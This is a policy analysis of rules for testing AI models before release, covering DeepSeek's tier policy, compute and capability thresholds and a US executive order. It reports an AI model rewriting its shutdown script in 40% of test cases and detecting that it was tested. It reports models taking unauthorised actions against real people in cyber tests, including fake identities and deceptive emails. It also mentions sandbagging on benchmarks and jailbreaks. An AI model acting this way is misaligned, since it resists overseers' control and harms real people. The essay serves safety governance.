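1. DeepSeek tests the model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to 赵 (2026) in *DeepSeek为开源划分"门槛"*, testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that release channel reduce the risk enough.
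2. If DeepSeek wants to publish the weights, it repeats the tests without the filters on its servers.
3. It compares the model in each area with two reference points, the strongest open-weight model available and the leading closed models.
4. It assigns the model a tier in each area.
5. Models in the upper two tiers need a "red-line analysis", which examines how close the model comes to a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable.
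6. An ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the publication of any model in the upper two tiers.

If $c$ is the candidate's level in one area, $o$ that of the strongest open model and $f$ that of the closed frontier, the tiers are

$$\text{tier} = \begin{cases} \text{L1} & \text{if } c < o \\ \text{L2} & \text{if } o \le c < f \\ \text{L3} & \text{if } c \ge f \end{cases}$$

DeepSeek can publish an L1 model under its standard procedures. For an L2 model, it must also take measures to reduce the risk, preferably ones that still work after publication, and consider a staged release (程, 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*). It can't publish an L3 model unless the analysis shows a documented safety margin below the red line. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that a model's overall benchmark ranking doesn't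 decide its tier, so a model that is average in most ways could be L3 for cyberattacks.

Kimi K3 illustrates how DeepSeek's policy would apply to another model, although the policy doesn't bind K3's developer, Moonshot. On the exploit-writing benchmark that CAISI and UK AISI used in July, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, then a leading open model, scored 24%. The closed Mythos Preview had scored 57.2% in CAISI's earlier test. Judged on that benchmark alone, K3 would have been L2 under the policy, and Moonshot would have needed a red-line analysis and a committee's approval before publishing it.

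When Moonshot published K3, the open reference point rose from 24% to 32%. A model that scored 30% would have been L2 before K3 came out and L1 afterwards, with no change in what it could do. Successive developers could each add a small amount of risk that adds up to a lot, and one careless developer could lower the requirements for all the others.

DeepSeek's policy partly addresses this. According to 程, its assessors must record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal contribution, which is the amount it adds beyond existing models. They also record how severe and how likely each harm is, and how uncertain they are. But the tier depends on the comparison with existing models, so the cumulative figure may get less attention for an L1 model. A testing law could add a fixed limit that doesn't rise when someone publishes a stronger model.

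The comparison can also leave out the cost of running a model. A model slightly weaker than the best open one would be L1 even if it ran on a laptop and the stronger one needed a rack of servers. Far more people could use the weaker model, so it might add more risk.

DeepSeek applies all these rules to itself. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and hasn't committed to publishing its full safety-margin analyses. The policy requires evaluation teams to be independent of release teams, but both work for a company with a commercial interest in the result. That interest could favour releasing the weights, which attracts developers to DeepSeek, or withholding them, which would keep customers on its online service. A government could borrow the method but should have its own testers choose the reference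 models and assign the tiers.

### The same model with and without guardrails

A week before DeepSeek published its policy, an outside evaluation showed how much a model's behaviour can depend on the form of release. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 with and without guardrails, the protections a provider adds around a model. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that, in a test that gave the model an opportunity to avoid being shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

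DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation, but Concordia designed and ran the tests, and the two agreed on payment in advance. DeepSeek had no power to revise the findings. The results call for caution mainly because the model often showed signs of detecting that it was being tested, particularly on the shutdown benchmark. It might behave differently in real use, so the 40% figure isn't a good estimate of how often the behavior would occur there. The comparison between 40% and 12% is more informative, since both figures come from the same model in the same kind of test.

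Guardrails also improved the model's resistance to misuse by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Without them, attackers who adapted their jailbreaks to the model lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Concordia ran all of these tests through an interface and didn't retrain the model to remove its refusals, which someone with the weights could do. The results without guardrails may therefore understate what a hostile user could get from a downloaded copy.

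These results support DeepSeek's decision to approve the two channels separately, but they also expose a weakness in its tiers. Concordia found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open models in every area, which would probably make it L1 in all of them. DeepSeek could then publish it under standard procedures unless its behaviour in tests was unacceptable. A model that tries to avoid shutdown in 40% of test cases should get a closer review than those procedures require, even if it isn't very capable.

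### The five models under each rule

The table considers release format alone, without the framework's other conditions.

| Model | Open models exempt | Same trigger for both | Stricter test for published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Covered for eleven days, then exempt | Covered | Ordinary test at launch, stricter one before publication |
| Composer 2 | Covered | Covered | Ordinary test |
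| Claude Fable 5 | Covered | Covered | Ordinary test |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Covered for ten weeks, then exempt | Covered | Ordinary test at launch, stricter one before publication |
| Rio 3.5 Open | Exempt | Covered | Stricter test |

With its other conditions applied, the August framework would probably have covered only Fable. Kimi K3 is Chinese, no government has published cyber results for Composer 2, and Ramkumar's sources doubted that Meta's models were advanced enough.

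An exemption for open models works badly for K3, because it lifts the testing requirement just when Moonshot loses the ability to withdraw the model. Covering both formats closes that gap, but it brings in all five models and thousands of less capable ones, so the rule needs a second condition based on computation or capability. Release format is more useful for deciding how to test a covered model. K3 and Muse Spark 1.2 should each have been tested without filters before their weights came out.

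Composer 2 needs its own test even under the stricter rule. Moonshot would have had to put Kimi K2.5 through the harder test before publishing it, but that test couldn't have measured the abilities Cursor added later.

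## Training-compute thresholds

A rule that covers both open and closed models needs another way to exclude the thousands of harmless ones. The European Union, California and New York have all used training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. This measure is appealing after the arguments over origin because it doesn't depend on whether the developer is in Beijing or California.

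Developers also know early how much compute a training run will use, whereas a capability test has to wait for a trained model. Large runs tie up thousands of chips for weeks or months, so developers have to plan them. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that a developer can tell one to three weeks before the main run starts whether it will pass a given threshold. They add that outsiders, such as the company renting out the chips, could check the amount of compute without seeing the developer's secrets. A high threshold also puts the burden on developers who can afford it.

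The case for using compute as a sign of danger is less direct. Erben and colleagues show across 231 language models that models trained with more compute predict text better. Better prediction tends to bring more ability, but the relationship weakens at each step from compute to prediction to ability. Compute roughly indicates a model's average score over many tasks, but it is an unreliable guide to any one task. This is a real weakness in a testing rule, which targets a few particular tasks, such as writing exploits.

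### Counting the operations

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

$$C = 6ND$$

Training compute is approximately $C \approx 6ND$, where $C$ is the compute in FLOP, $N$ is the number of active parameters, and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. When the model reads a token, each active parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to about six per parameter per token.

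The word "active" matters because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for example, has 896 sub-networks, called "experts", and uses 16 of them for each token. Only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters count towards $N$.

DeepSeek-V3 makes a good worked example because its developer published the figures. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its successor R1, which has the same architecture, uses 37 billion parameters at a time, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. This gives

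$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

or about a third of the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$.

A regulator can check such a figure against the hardware. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million hours of chip time for V3, so each chip must have averaged about 330 trillion useful operations per second. That is plausible, at about a third of the chip's rated speed at 16-bit precision. If the implied speed were above the rated one, the developer would need to explain the discrepancy. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates for this reason.

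By the same formula, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens reaches $10^{25}$ FLOP at about 56 billion active parameters and $10^{26}$ FLOP, the threshold in the American laws, at about 560 billion.

Kimi K3's active parameter count is public, but a firm estimate of its training compute also requires the number of training tokens, which *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a detailed summary of Moonshot's paper, doesn't give. K3 would reach $10^{25}$ FLOP at about 16 trillion tokens and $10^{26}$ at about 160 trillion. Its predecessor was trained on 15.5 trillion, according to Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025). The same amount would put K3's main run at $9.7 \times 10^{24}$, just under the European threshold, and 30 trillion would put it at $1.9 \times 10^{25}$. Since Moonshot also did a great deal of further training, K3 is probably over $10^{25}$. It is almost certainly under $10^{26}$,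 because reaching that would take about ten times K2's data, which would be an extraordinary amount.

The estimate for Composer 2 takes one more step because Cursor built it on another model, Kimi K2.5. K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, and AgentWiki gives its training data as 15 trillion tokens, which comes to $2.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. K2.5 is an upgrade of K2, and if those tokens were in addition to K2's own, the figure is about $5.9 \times 10^{24}$. Cursor said that the base accounted for a quarter of Composer 2's compute, which puts the total between $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ and $2.3 \times 10^{25}$. On these figures, the base model was below the European threshold and Cursor's additional compute took Composer 2 over it.

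### What the European rules require

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those that are among the most advanced and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, which can happen before training starts. The developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. It runs the evaluations itself and doesn't need the Commission's approval to release the model.

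A developer can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, for example by submitting benchmark results. The developer has the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission doesn't accept good safeguards as a reason to reclassify a model, which is sensible because the evaluation is supposed to find out whether the safeguards work.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Europe therefore supplements its compute threshold with a looser capability threshold. Designation could close many coverage gaps, but only after somebody has noticed the model, and for an open-weight model that may be after thousands of people have downloaded it.

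Companies that adapt another developer's model are mostly exempt from these duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they count as providers of a model only if their own work uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If $B$ is the original compute and $A$ the addition, the condition $A > B/3$ is equivalent to $A > 0.25\,(A+B)$, which is the 25% share in the American AI Diffusion Rule. Cursor, with an $A$ of about three times $B$, is far above this threshold. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the rule is hard to apply when the original compute is unknown. Even for K2.5, whose developer publishes more than most, the estimate above varies by a factor of two.

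The Commission treats a model that its original developer keeps training as the same model, both before and after release. Muse Spark 1.2 and the slightly different version that Meta later published are therefore one model under the Act. Meta has to keep assessing it, but the second release doesn't require a new notification.

Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties unless they have systemic risk. Developers therefore can't avoid the safety evaluation by publishing a model's weights, although they can under the White House framework of August 2026. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that developers also lose the exemption if they charge for commercial use.

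The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk uses of AI. It changed Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them, which contain the rules on systemic risk, so the training-compute threshold is still $10^{25}$ floating-point operations.

### California, New York and the Biden order

The American state laws use a threshold ten times as high and require less. California's SB 53 was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of frontier models, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same threshold and nearly the same duties,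 because the state rewrote it in March 2026 to match SB 53.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes two levels of duty. Before deploying a new frontier model, any developer must publish a transparency report covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Neither law requires developers to submit the model to a government tester.

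The penalties are small for companies of that size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that California caps its penalties at $1 million per violation. New York cut its maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

The revenue condition reasonably limits paperwork, but it has little to do with danger. Zhipu, which had revenue of $105 million in 2025, would have been exempt from the heavier duties in 2026 no matter how much compute it used.

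The $10^{26}$ threshold dates from October 2023, when President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to tell the government about training runs above that amount and share the results of their safety tests. Developers didn't need permission to release their models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Before then, California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, which set a threshold of $100 million in training costs, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The amount of compute that $100 million covered would have changed with the price of chips.

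### A first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler published the best-known defence of compute thresholds in 2024. They accepted that compute is a crude measure of risk, but argued that regulators should use it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and shouldn't rely on it alone to decide what a developer must do about a model.

Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, published the best-known critique the same year. She called the existing thresholds shortsighted and expected them to fail. She argued that the relation between compute and ability keeps changing, and that small models often beat much larger ones from a year or two earlier. She also saw no good evidence that danger begins at $10^{25}$ or $10^{26}$ rather than at some other level.

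Using compute as a filter to select models for closer examination partly answers the objection that compute is an imperfect measure of risk, because a harmless model caught by the filter faces only a short additional check. But a dangerous model below the threshold is never examined more closely, so the small, capable models Hooker describes are a problem for the filter too.

Later work has mostly accepted her evidence while keeping Heim and Koessler's conclusion. The 2025 study for the Commission, which Heim co-wrote, says that the correlation between compute and capabilities has weakened. It recommends using thresholds to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models and abandons the aim of tracking a fixed level of capability over time. *Beyond Training* (2026) still calls compute thresholds a useful pre-screen but argues that they can't govern what happens after training. *Frontier AI Auditing*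 (2026) is more sceptical and uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong. It instead defines frontier AI by performance, as anything no more than a year behind the best.

### Thresholds that go out of date

A fixed threshold catches more models every year as developers use more computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the computation used for frontier systems doubles about every six months. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would pass the European threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law but had not committed to doing so.

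Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to $10^{26}$. With compute doubling every six months, this tenfold increase would last about 20 months before the same crowding returned. They also suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, or keeping it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

More efficient training methods are an argument for lowering the threshold. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports Moonshot's estimate that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as that of its predecessor, K2, measured by improvement for a given amount of compute. Part of the gain came from a way of handling long texts that takes less compute, and part from better data and a design that uses a smaller share of the model at a time. If Moonshot is right, the newer methods need only $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to match K2-style training with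 $10^{25}$, and a threshold meant to cover every model of that ability would have had to fall by 60% in one year.

Whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold over time depends on the rule's purpose. It should raise the threshold as the frontier advances if the rule is meant to cover only the newest and strongest models, but lower it if the rule is meant to cover every model that can write a working exploit, because an exploit doesn't become harmless when a better model comes out. Erben and colleagues point out that society can adapt to an ability, for instance by using AI to fix software flaws, which would justify some loosening. But defenders need time to adapt, and a threshold tied only to the largest training run could rise before they have finished.

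Differences in efficiency also make a compute threshold less neutral between countries than it seems. American export controls limited Chinese developers' access to advanced chips. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, said the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to concentrate on research and efficiency, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). A developer short of chips will tend to use less compute to reach a given level of capability. A compute threshold will therefore exempt some Chinese models while covering American ones that are no more capable.

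### Ability that the count misses

Reinforcement learning has made total training compute harder to predict. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of DeepSeek R1's compute was used for training after the main run, which they considered a sign of change in 2025. About three-quarters of Composer 2's compute was used after Moonshot had finished the base model. Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated practice environments) to train and evaluate K3.

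The European and Californian rules count training done after the main run, so the main difficulty is timing. A developer can forecast the compute for its main run well, but it may continue reinforcement learning for as long as the model keeps improving, including after release. The model could then pass the threshold when it already has users, so the Commission tells developers to keep monitoring their totals. A rule that requires testing before release would need a provision for models that pass the threshold afterwards.

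Other methods make models more capable with hardly any computation. *Beyond Training* lists four from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computation when a model runs. Distillation and merging raise the same problem. The table gives rough figures for three cases, counting two operations per active parameter for each token a model generates, and three per parameter for a merge.

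| Action | Operations | Share of $10^{25}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting 10 billion tokens from a model with a trillion active parameters | $2 \times 10^{22}$ | 0.2% |
| Merging two models of 397 billion parameters, the size of Rio 3.5 Open | $1.2 \times 10^{12}$ | About one part in 8 trillion |
| Having Kimi K3 write 10 million tokens during an attack | $2 \times 10^{18}$ | 0.00002% |

In distillation, the student model benefits from the teacher's training without repeating the computation. Training K3 on those 10 billion tokens would add only about $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations. A rule could add the teacher's whole training compute to the student's, but then a model trained on only a few thousand of the teacher's answers would be assigned all of that compute. It is clearer what to count when the developer trained the teachers itself. Moonshot trained nine specialised models and distilled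 them into K3, and the AI Act's recitals, its explanatory preamble, define training compute broadly enough to include the compute used to train those models.

Merging models is the most extreme case because it takes so little computation that any threshold low enough to cover it would also cover ordinary spreadsheet use. A regulator could instead count the parent models' training compute toward the merged model, which makes sense because that training produced its abilities. But the European one-third rule counts only the compute that the modifier adds, so a plain merge creates no duties for the person who makes it.

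Computation at the time of use is harder to fit into any rule about training. A model that reasons at greater length, or makes several attempts and picks the best, can solve problems it would otherwise fail. Moonshot AI set K3 to maximum thinking effort by default at launch. The weights and the training total are the same at every setting, and users with their own hardware can choose to use more computation. A training-compute threshold can't account for this extra computation, but testers can allow for it by letting the model use plenty during tests.

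Counting only active parameters also misses a source of ability, because a model with many experts stores far more parameters than it uses for any one token, and the extra ones help. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* estimated that a design about as sparse as K3's is worth roughly six times its raw compute. This is one person's rule of thumb, but if it is right, two models with the same count could differ a good deal in ability.

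### Developers who publish no figures

All of these rules depend on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check the reported figures or detect unreported training runs. Erben and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers and requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks must. They doubt that complete verification is feasible without new laws or international agreements.

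Hiding a large run may also be getting easier. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines methods that spread training over many smaller sites instead of one conspicuous data centre. The total compute and the legal duty stay the same, but the run is harder for an inspector to notice. The paper recommends that regulators register clusters of chips above a certain speed or memory size, track individual chips, and examine company accounts.

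Outsiders can also estimate a model's training compute from its performance. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public list of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, searches benchmark tables for models that score as well as ones known to have passed that amount. This is a decent way to catch developers who underreport their compute. But a regulator who uses compute as a proxy for capability has little reason to estimate it from benchmark scores, since the scores already measure capability more directly.

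A developer abroad may not report its training compute. Mowshowitz predicts that Moonshot won't comply with the Californian or European rules, and that neither government will do anything about it for now. His prediction points to a limit of triggers that ignore nationality, which is that regulators can't get honest compute figures equally well from all the developers who have a duty to report them.

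### The five models under each threshold

| Model | Estimated training compute | More than $10^{25}$ | More than $10^{26}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | About $1$ to $2 \times 10^{25}$ for the main run, with 16 to 30 trillion tokens | Probably | Almost certainly not |
| Composer 2 | $1.2$ to $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ | Probably | No |
| Claude Fable 5 | Perhaps $2 \times 10^{26}$ | Almost certainly | Probably |
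| Muse Spark 1.2 | Uncertain | Probably | Probably not |
| Rio 3.5 Open | About $10^{12}$ for the merge itself | Only if the parents' training counts, and perhaps not then | Very unlikely |

The estimate for Fable is the weakest. Anthropic doesn't publish its training compute, so the estimate relies on the same commenter's guess, based partly on Anthropic's prices, that Mythos 5, which shares Fable's underlying model, has 1.3 trillion active parameters. Training on 30 trillion tokens would then give $2.3 \times 10^{26}$. If Muse Spark 1.2 was trained on 30 trillion tokens, it would have had to use more than two-thirds of its 816 billion parameters at a time to reach $10^{26}$, which is unlikely for a model that runs on two desktop computers.

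The American threshold would therefore cover Fable and probably none of the others. This is a serious gap, because K3, which anyone can download, took over a small simulated company network in one of ten attempts. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run might also miss K3, if the guess about Mythos 5 is right.

The European threshold does better, but K3 is so close to it that a difference of a trillion training tokens could decide whether its main run alone was enough. It also covers tens of other models, too many for a small agency to test thoroughly. The $10^{25}$ threshold is still useful as a trigger for a duty to notify, which puts little burden on a developer. Officials would have learned that K3 and Composer 2 were coming while there was still time to arrange a test, though they would probably have learned nothing about Rio's merge.

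## Measured capability as the trigger

A capability threshold could close the gap that the American compute threshold leaves for Kimi K3, because it is based on directly testing whether a model can, for example, take over a company network. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises lawmakers to start from a threshold that matches the rule's purpose. For a rule meant to stop people misusing AI for cyberattacks, that means looking at how well models carry out cyberattacks.

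### The parts of a capability threshold

A capability threshold has four parts:

1. The dangerous task, such as breaking into a company's network.
2. The measurement, meaning a particular test and a way of scoring it.
3. The cut-off, the score at which a model becomes covered.
4. The state of the model during the test. This includes whether its safeguards are on, which tools it has, and how much elicitation the testers do (the effort they make to bring out the most it can do).

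Suppose a law covered any model that finished a simulated network attack at least once in ten attempts. The test would be the 32-step attack that CAISI and UK AISI used, run with the model's filters off and standard hacking tools available. K3 finished once, so it would be covered, but it would be exempt if the law required two successes.

The California report compares thresholds of this kind to the US limit on lead in children's products, which is 100 parts per million in a laboratory test. The comparison is limited because an AI model's measured capability depends on how hard testers try to draw it out, while any competent laboratory will find about the same amount of lead. Two agencies could apply the same threshold to the same model and disagree because one gave it better tools or more time.

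Safeguards also make a large difference to a model's measured score. A tester might find Claude Fable 5 unimpressive at hacking with Anthropic's filters on, but it should match Mythos 5 with them off. A trigger should use the score without safeguards. Otherwise a developer could avoid the full review by training its model to refuse the screening questions, and nobody would check how easily users could undo the refusals.

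Testing models without safeguards is itself risky. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off key safety filters for its cyber tests. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. A law that made such tests compulsory would also have to require facilities that can contain them.

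### A fixed cut-off or the state of the art

Lawmakers can set the cut-off as a fixed score or tie it to the best models of the day. If $s$ is a model's score, the two rules are

$$s \ge c \qquad \text{and} \qquad s \ge k \, s_{\max}$$

where $c$ is a constant, $s_{\max}$ is the best score any model has achieved, and $k$ is a fraction. Take ExploitBench, the exploit-writing benchmark on which K3 scored 32% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.2%. With $k$ at one half, the moving cut-off would have been 28.6%, and K3 would have been covered. Once some later model reached 80%, the cut-off would rise to 40%. A new model exactly as good as K3 would then be exempt.

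The Center for Data Innovation favours a moving definition because it wants frontier laws to focus on today's most advanced models instead of every model that crosses an old threshold. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out that a definition based on a fixed level of risk has the drawback of eventually including models far behind the best. But a moving definition, like a moving compute threshold, drops older kinds of model that can still do damage.

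The frontier can also move quickly. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and on 5 May Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 matched it.

"State of the art" has several meanings as well. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* uses "frontier" for models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, and calls the term a "moving relative benchmark". Heim and Koessler also read similar wording in the EU's AI Act as a moving standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes models up to a year behind. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares a new model with those that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, so it would meet the one-year definition but not the strictest one.

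A moving cut-off needn't surprise developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) describes one for training compute, in which a regulator uses the largest existing model as the reference point for the next three months. An agency could do the same with test scores and announce the cut-off each quarter. It could also keep a fixed cut-off alongside the moving one, so that a model able to take over a network would stay covered even if other models became much more capable.

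### Executive Order 14409

The US government has had a voluntary, secret capability threshold since the summer of 2026. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to create two things.

One was a "classified benchmarking process" to measure models' advanced cyber capabilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early.

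The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to those partners, so the public may wait longer. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. The White House called off the signing of that draft in May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks lobbied against it, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

The order specifies only one of the four parts of a threshold, the broad task of cyber operations. It leaves the test, the cut-off and the state of the model to officials. In August, they built a framework based on the order that covers only closed models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had warned in July that the order could leave gaps if officials drew the criteria narrowly, if major developers declined to take part, or if the review was too short to find the risks.

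Under Section 3(c), the order's testing provisions can't be read to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so officials can't use them to make testing compulsory. But the clause doesn't restrict powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the result is licensing in all but name. Its other main example is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI limited to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request. By 8 July, the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is right that such a request is hard to refuse, though a delay of under two weeks is much less burdensome than most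 licensing systems.

Breaking Defense (2026) reported that developers can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking, which is true only in the sense that the order doesn't require their consent. The order gives the NSA no power to demand an unreleased model, so without the developer's cooperation the agency can test only models it can already access. The NSA's deputy director has said that the agency wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026).

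### A cut-off that developers can't see

A developer can't look up whether its next model will be covered. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the cut-off is classified and that officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria, though it usually does when a federal agency sets a standard.

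The order lets developers ask. That may work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which commented on a draft of the framework, but it works less well for companies that officials didn't invite to the August briefing. Even the companies that attended have had to rely on memory because, Axios reported, officials didn't let them scan or photograph the document. Moonshot seems unlikely to ask, because a foreign developer that did would have to hand its unreleased model to an American spy agency, and Ropes & Gray expects that to raise security concerns in the developer's own country.

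There are two good reasons to keep test questions secret. Heim and Koessler warn that companies can design models to do badly on an easy benchmark while keeping the ability it measures. Published questions can also end up in training data, which makes later scores too high. Neither reason justifies hiding the cut-off or the test conditions. Examination boards publish the syllabus but keep the questions secret, and a testing agency could similarly publish the type of task, the cut-off, the tools allowed and some practice problems. Some developers would then aim for a score just under the cut-off, but they would have to make a less dangerous model to get it honestly.

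Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory act as independent assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. The proposal would improve the accuracy of the test, but a developer would still not know the cut-off in advance. The order also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer would need some other legal basis to challenge its score.

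Pressure to publish the framework has had little effect. In September, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies had been sued amid criticism of how little they had disclosed about the tests. On 13 October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed which models the framework covers among the questions that still had no public answer.

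### The circularity objection

A capability threshold appears circular, because somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law requires it to be tested. Heim and Koessler conclude that capability tests are, for now, unsuitable as a first filter, which should rely on something regulators can measure easily and early. Developers learn a model's abilities only during and after training, when a long review is most disruptive. The August framework made this worse by calling for models as close to release as possible. Those versions are most like what users will get, but testing them so late leaves little time for repairs.

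The usual answer is to use two tests. Every developer runs a cheap, automated screen, and only models that score above the cut-off go to experts for a full review. Doctors do the same when they offer a blood test to a whole age group and a biopsy to the few patients with a worrying result. The screen's result is then a clear trigger for the full review. The screen also needs a trigger, but it can be very broad because screening places little burden on developers.

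Lawmakers would still have to decide who takes the screen. Like Heim and Koessler, the California report and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) support a role for training compute as a first filter, though this could exempt merged models like Rio's. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests covering the large developers at the frontier instead of particular models. This avoids the circularity, since officials know who those developers are before any model exists. The California report advises against thresholds based on a company's size, because small companies such as DeepSeek can build powerful models. That objection is convincing for a screen, since Rio's city technology agency wouldn't be on a list of frontier developers but published a model with 397 billion parameters.

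If developers run the screen themselves, some will wrongly conclude that their models pass. The California report cites an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide whether it covered them, and many did nothing. Spot checks would help. Anyone can repeat a test on published weights, but inspectors can test an unreleased or closed model only if the developer gives them access.

### A worked example

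Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year and 20 are dangerous. The screen flags 90% of the dangerous models and clears 95% of the other 980, so it finds 18 dangerous models, misses 2 and raises 49 false alarms. Experts review 67 models instead of 1,000, and about a quarter of the 67 are dangerous.

If the scores of dangerous and harmless models each follow a bell curve of the same width, the 90% and 95% rates put their averages about 2.9 standard deviations apart. That gap determines the results at every other cut-off the agency could choose. The last column also assumes that each full review takes 30 days and that models arrive evenly through the year.

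| Cut-off | Dangerous models found | Missed | False alarms | Full reviews | Reviews under way at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much higher | 10 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| Higher | 16 | 4 | 18 | 34 | 3 |
| Original | 18 | 2 | 49 | 67 | 6 |
| Lower | 19 | 1 | 98 | 117 | 10 |
| Much lower | 19.8 | 0.2 | 269 | 289 | 24 |

Each additional dangerous model found brings more false alarms than the last. Lowering the original cut-off by one step finds one more dangerous model and adds 49 false alarms. That is worth doing if missing a dangerous model is more than 49 times as bad as reviewing a harmless one for a month. It surely is for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but it may not be for one that is slightly better than existing models at writing exploits. The agency also needs enough staff for ten reviews at once, because a queue would delay both harmless and dangerous models.

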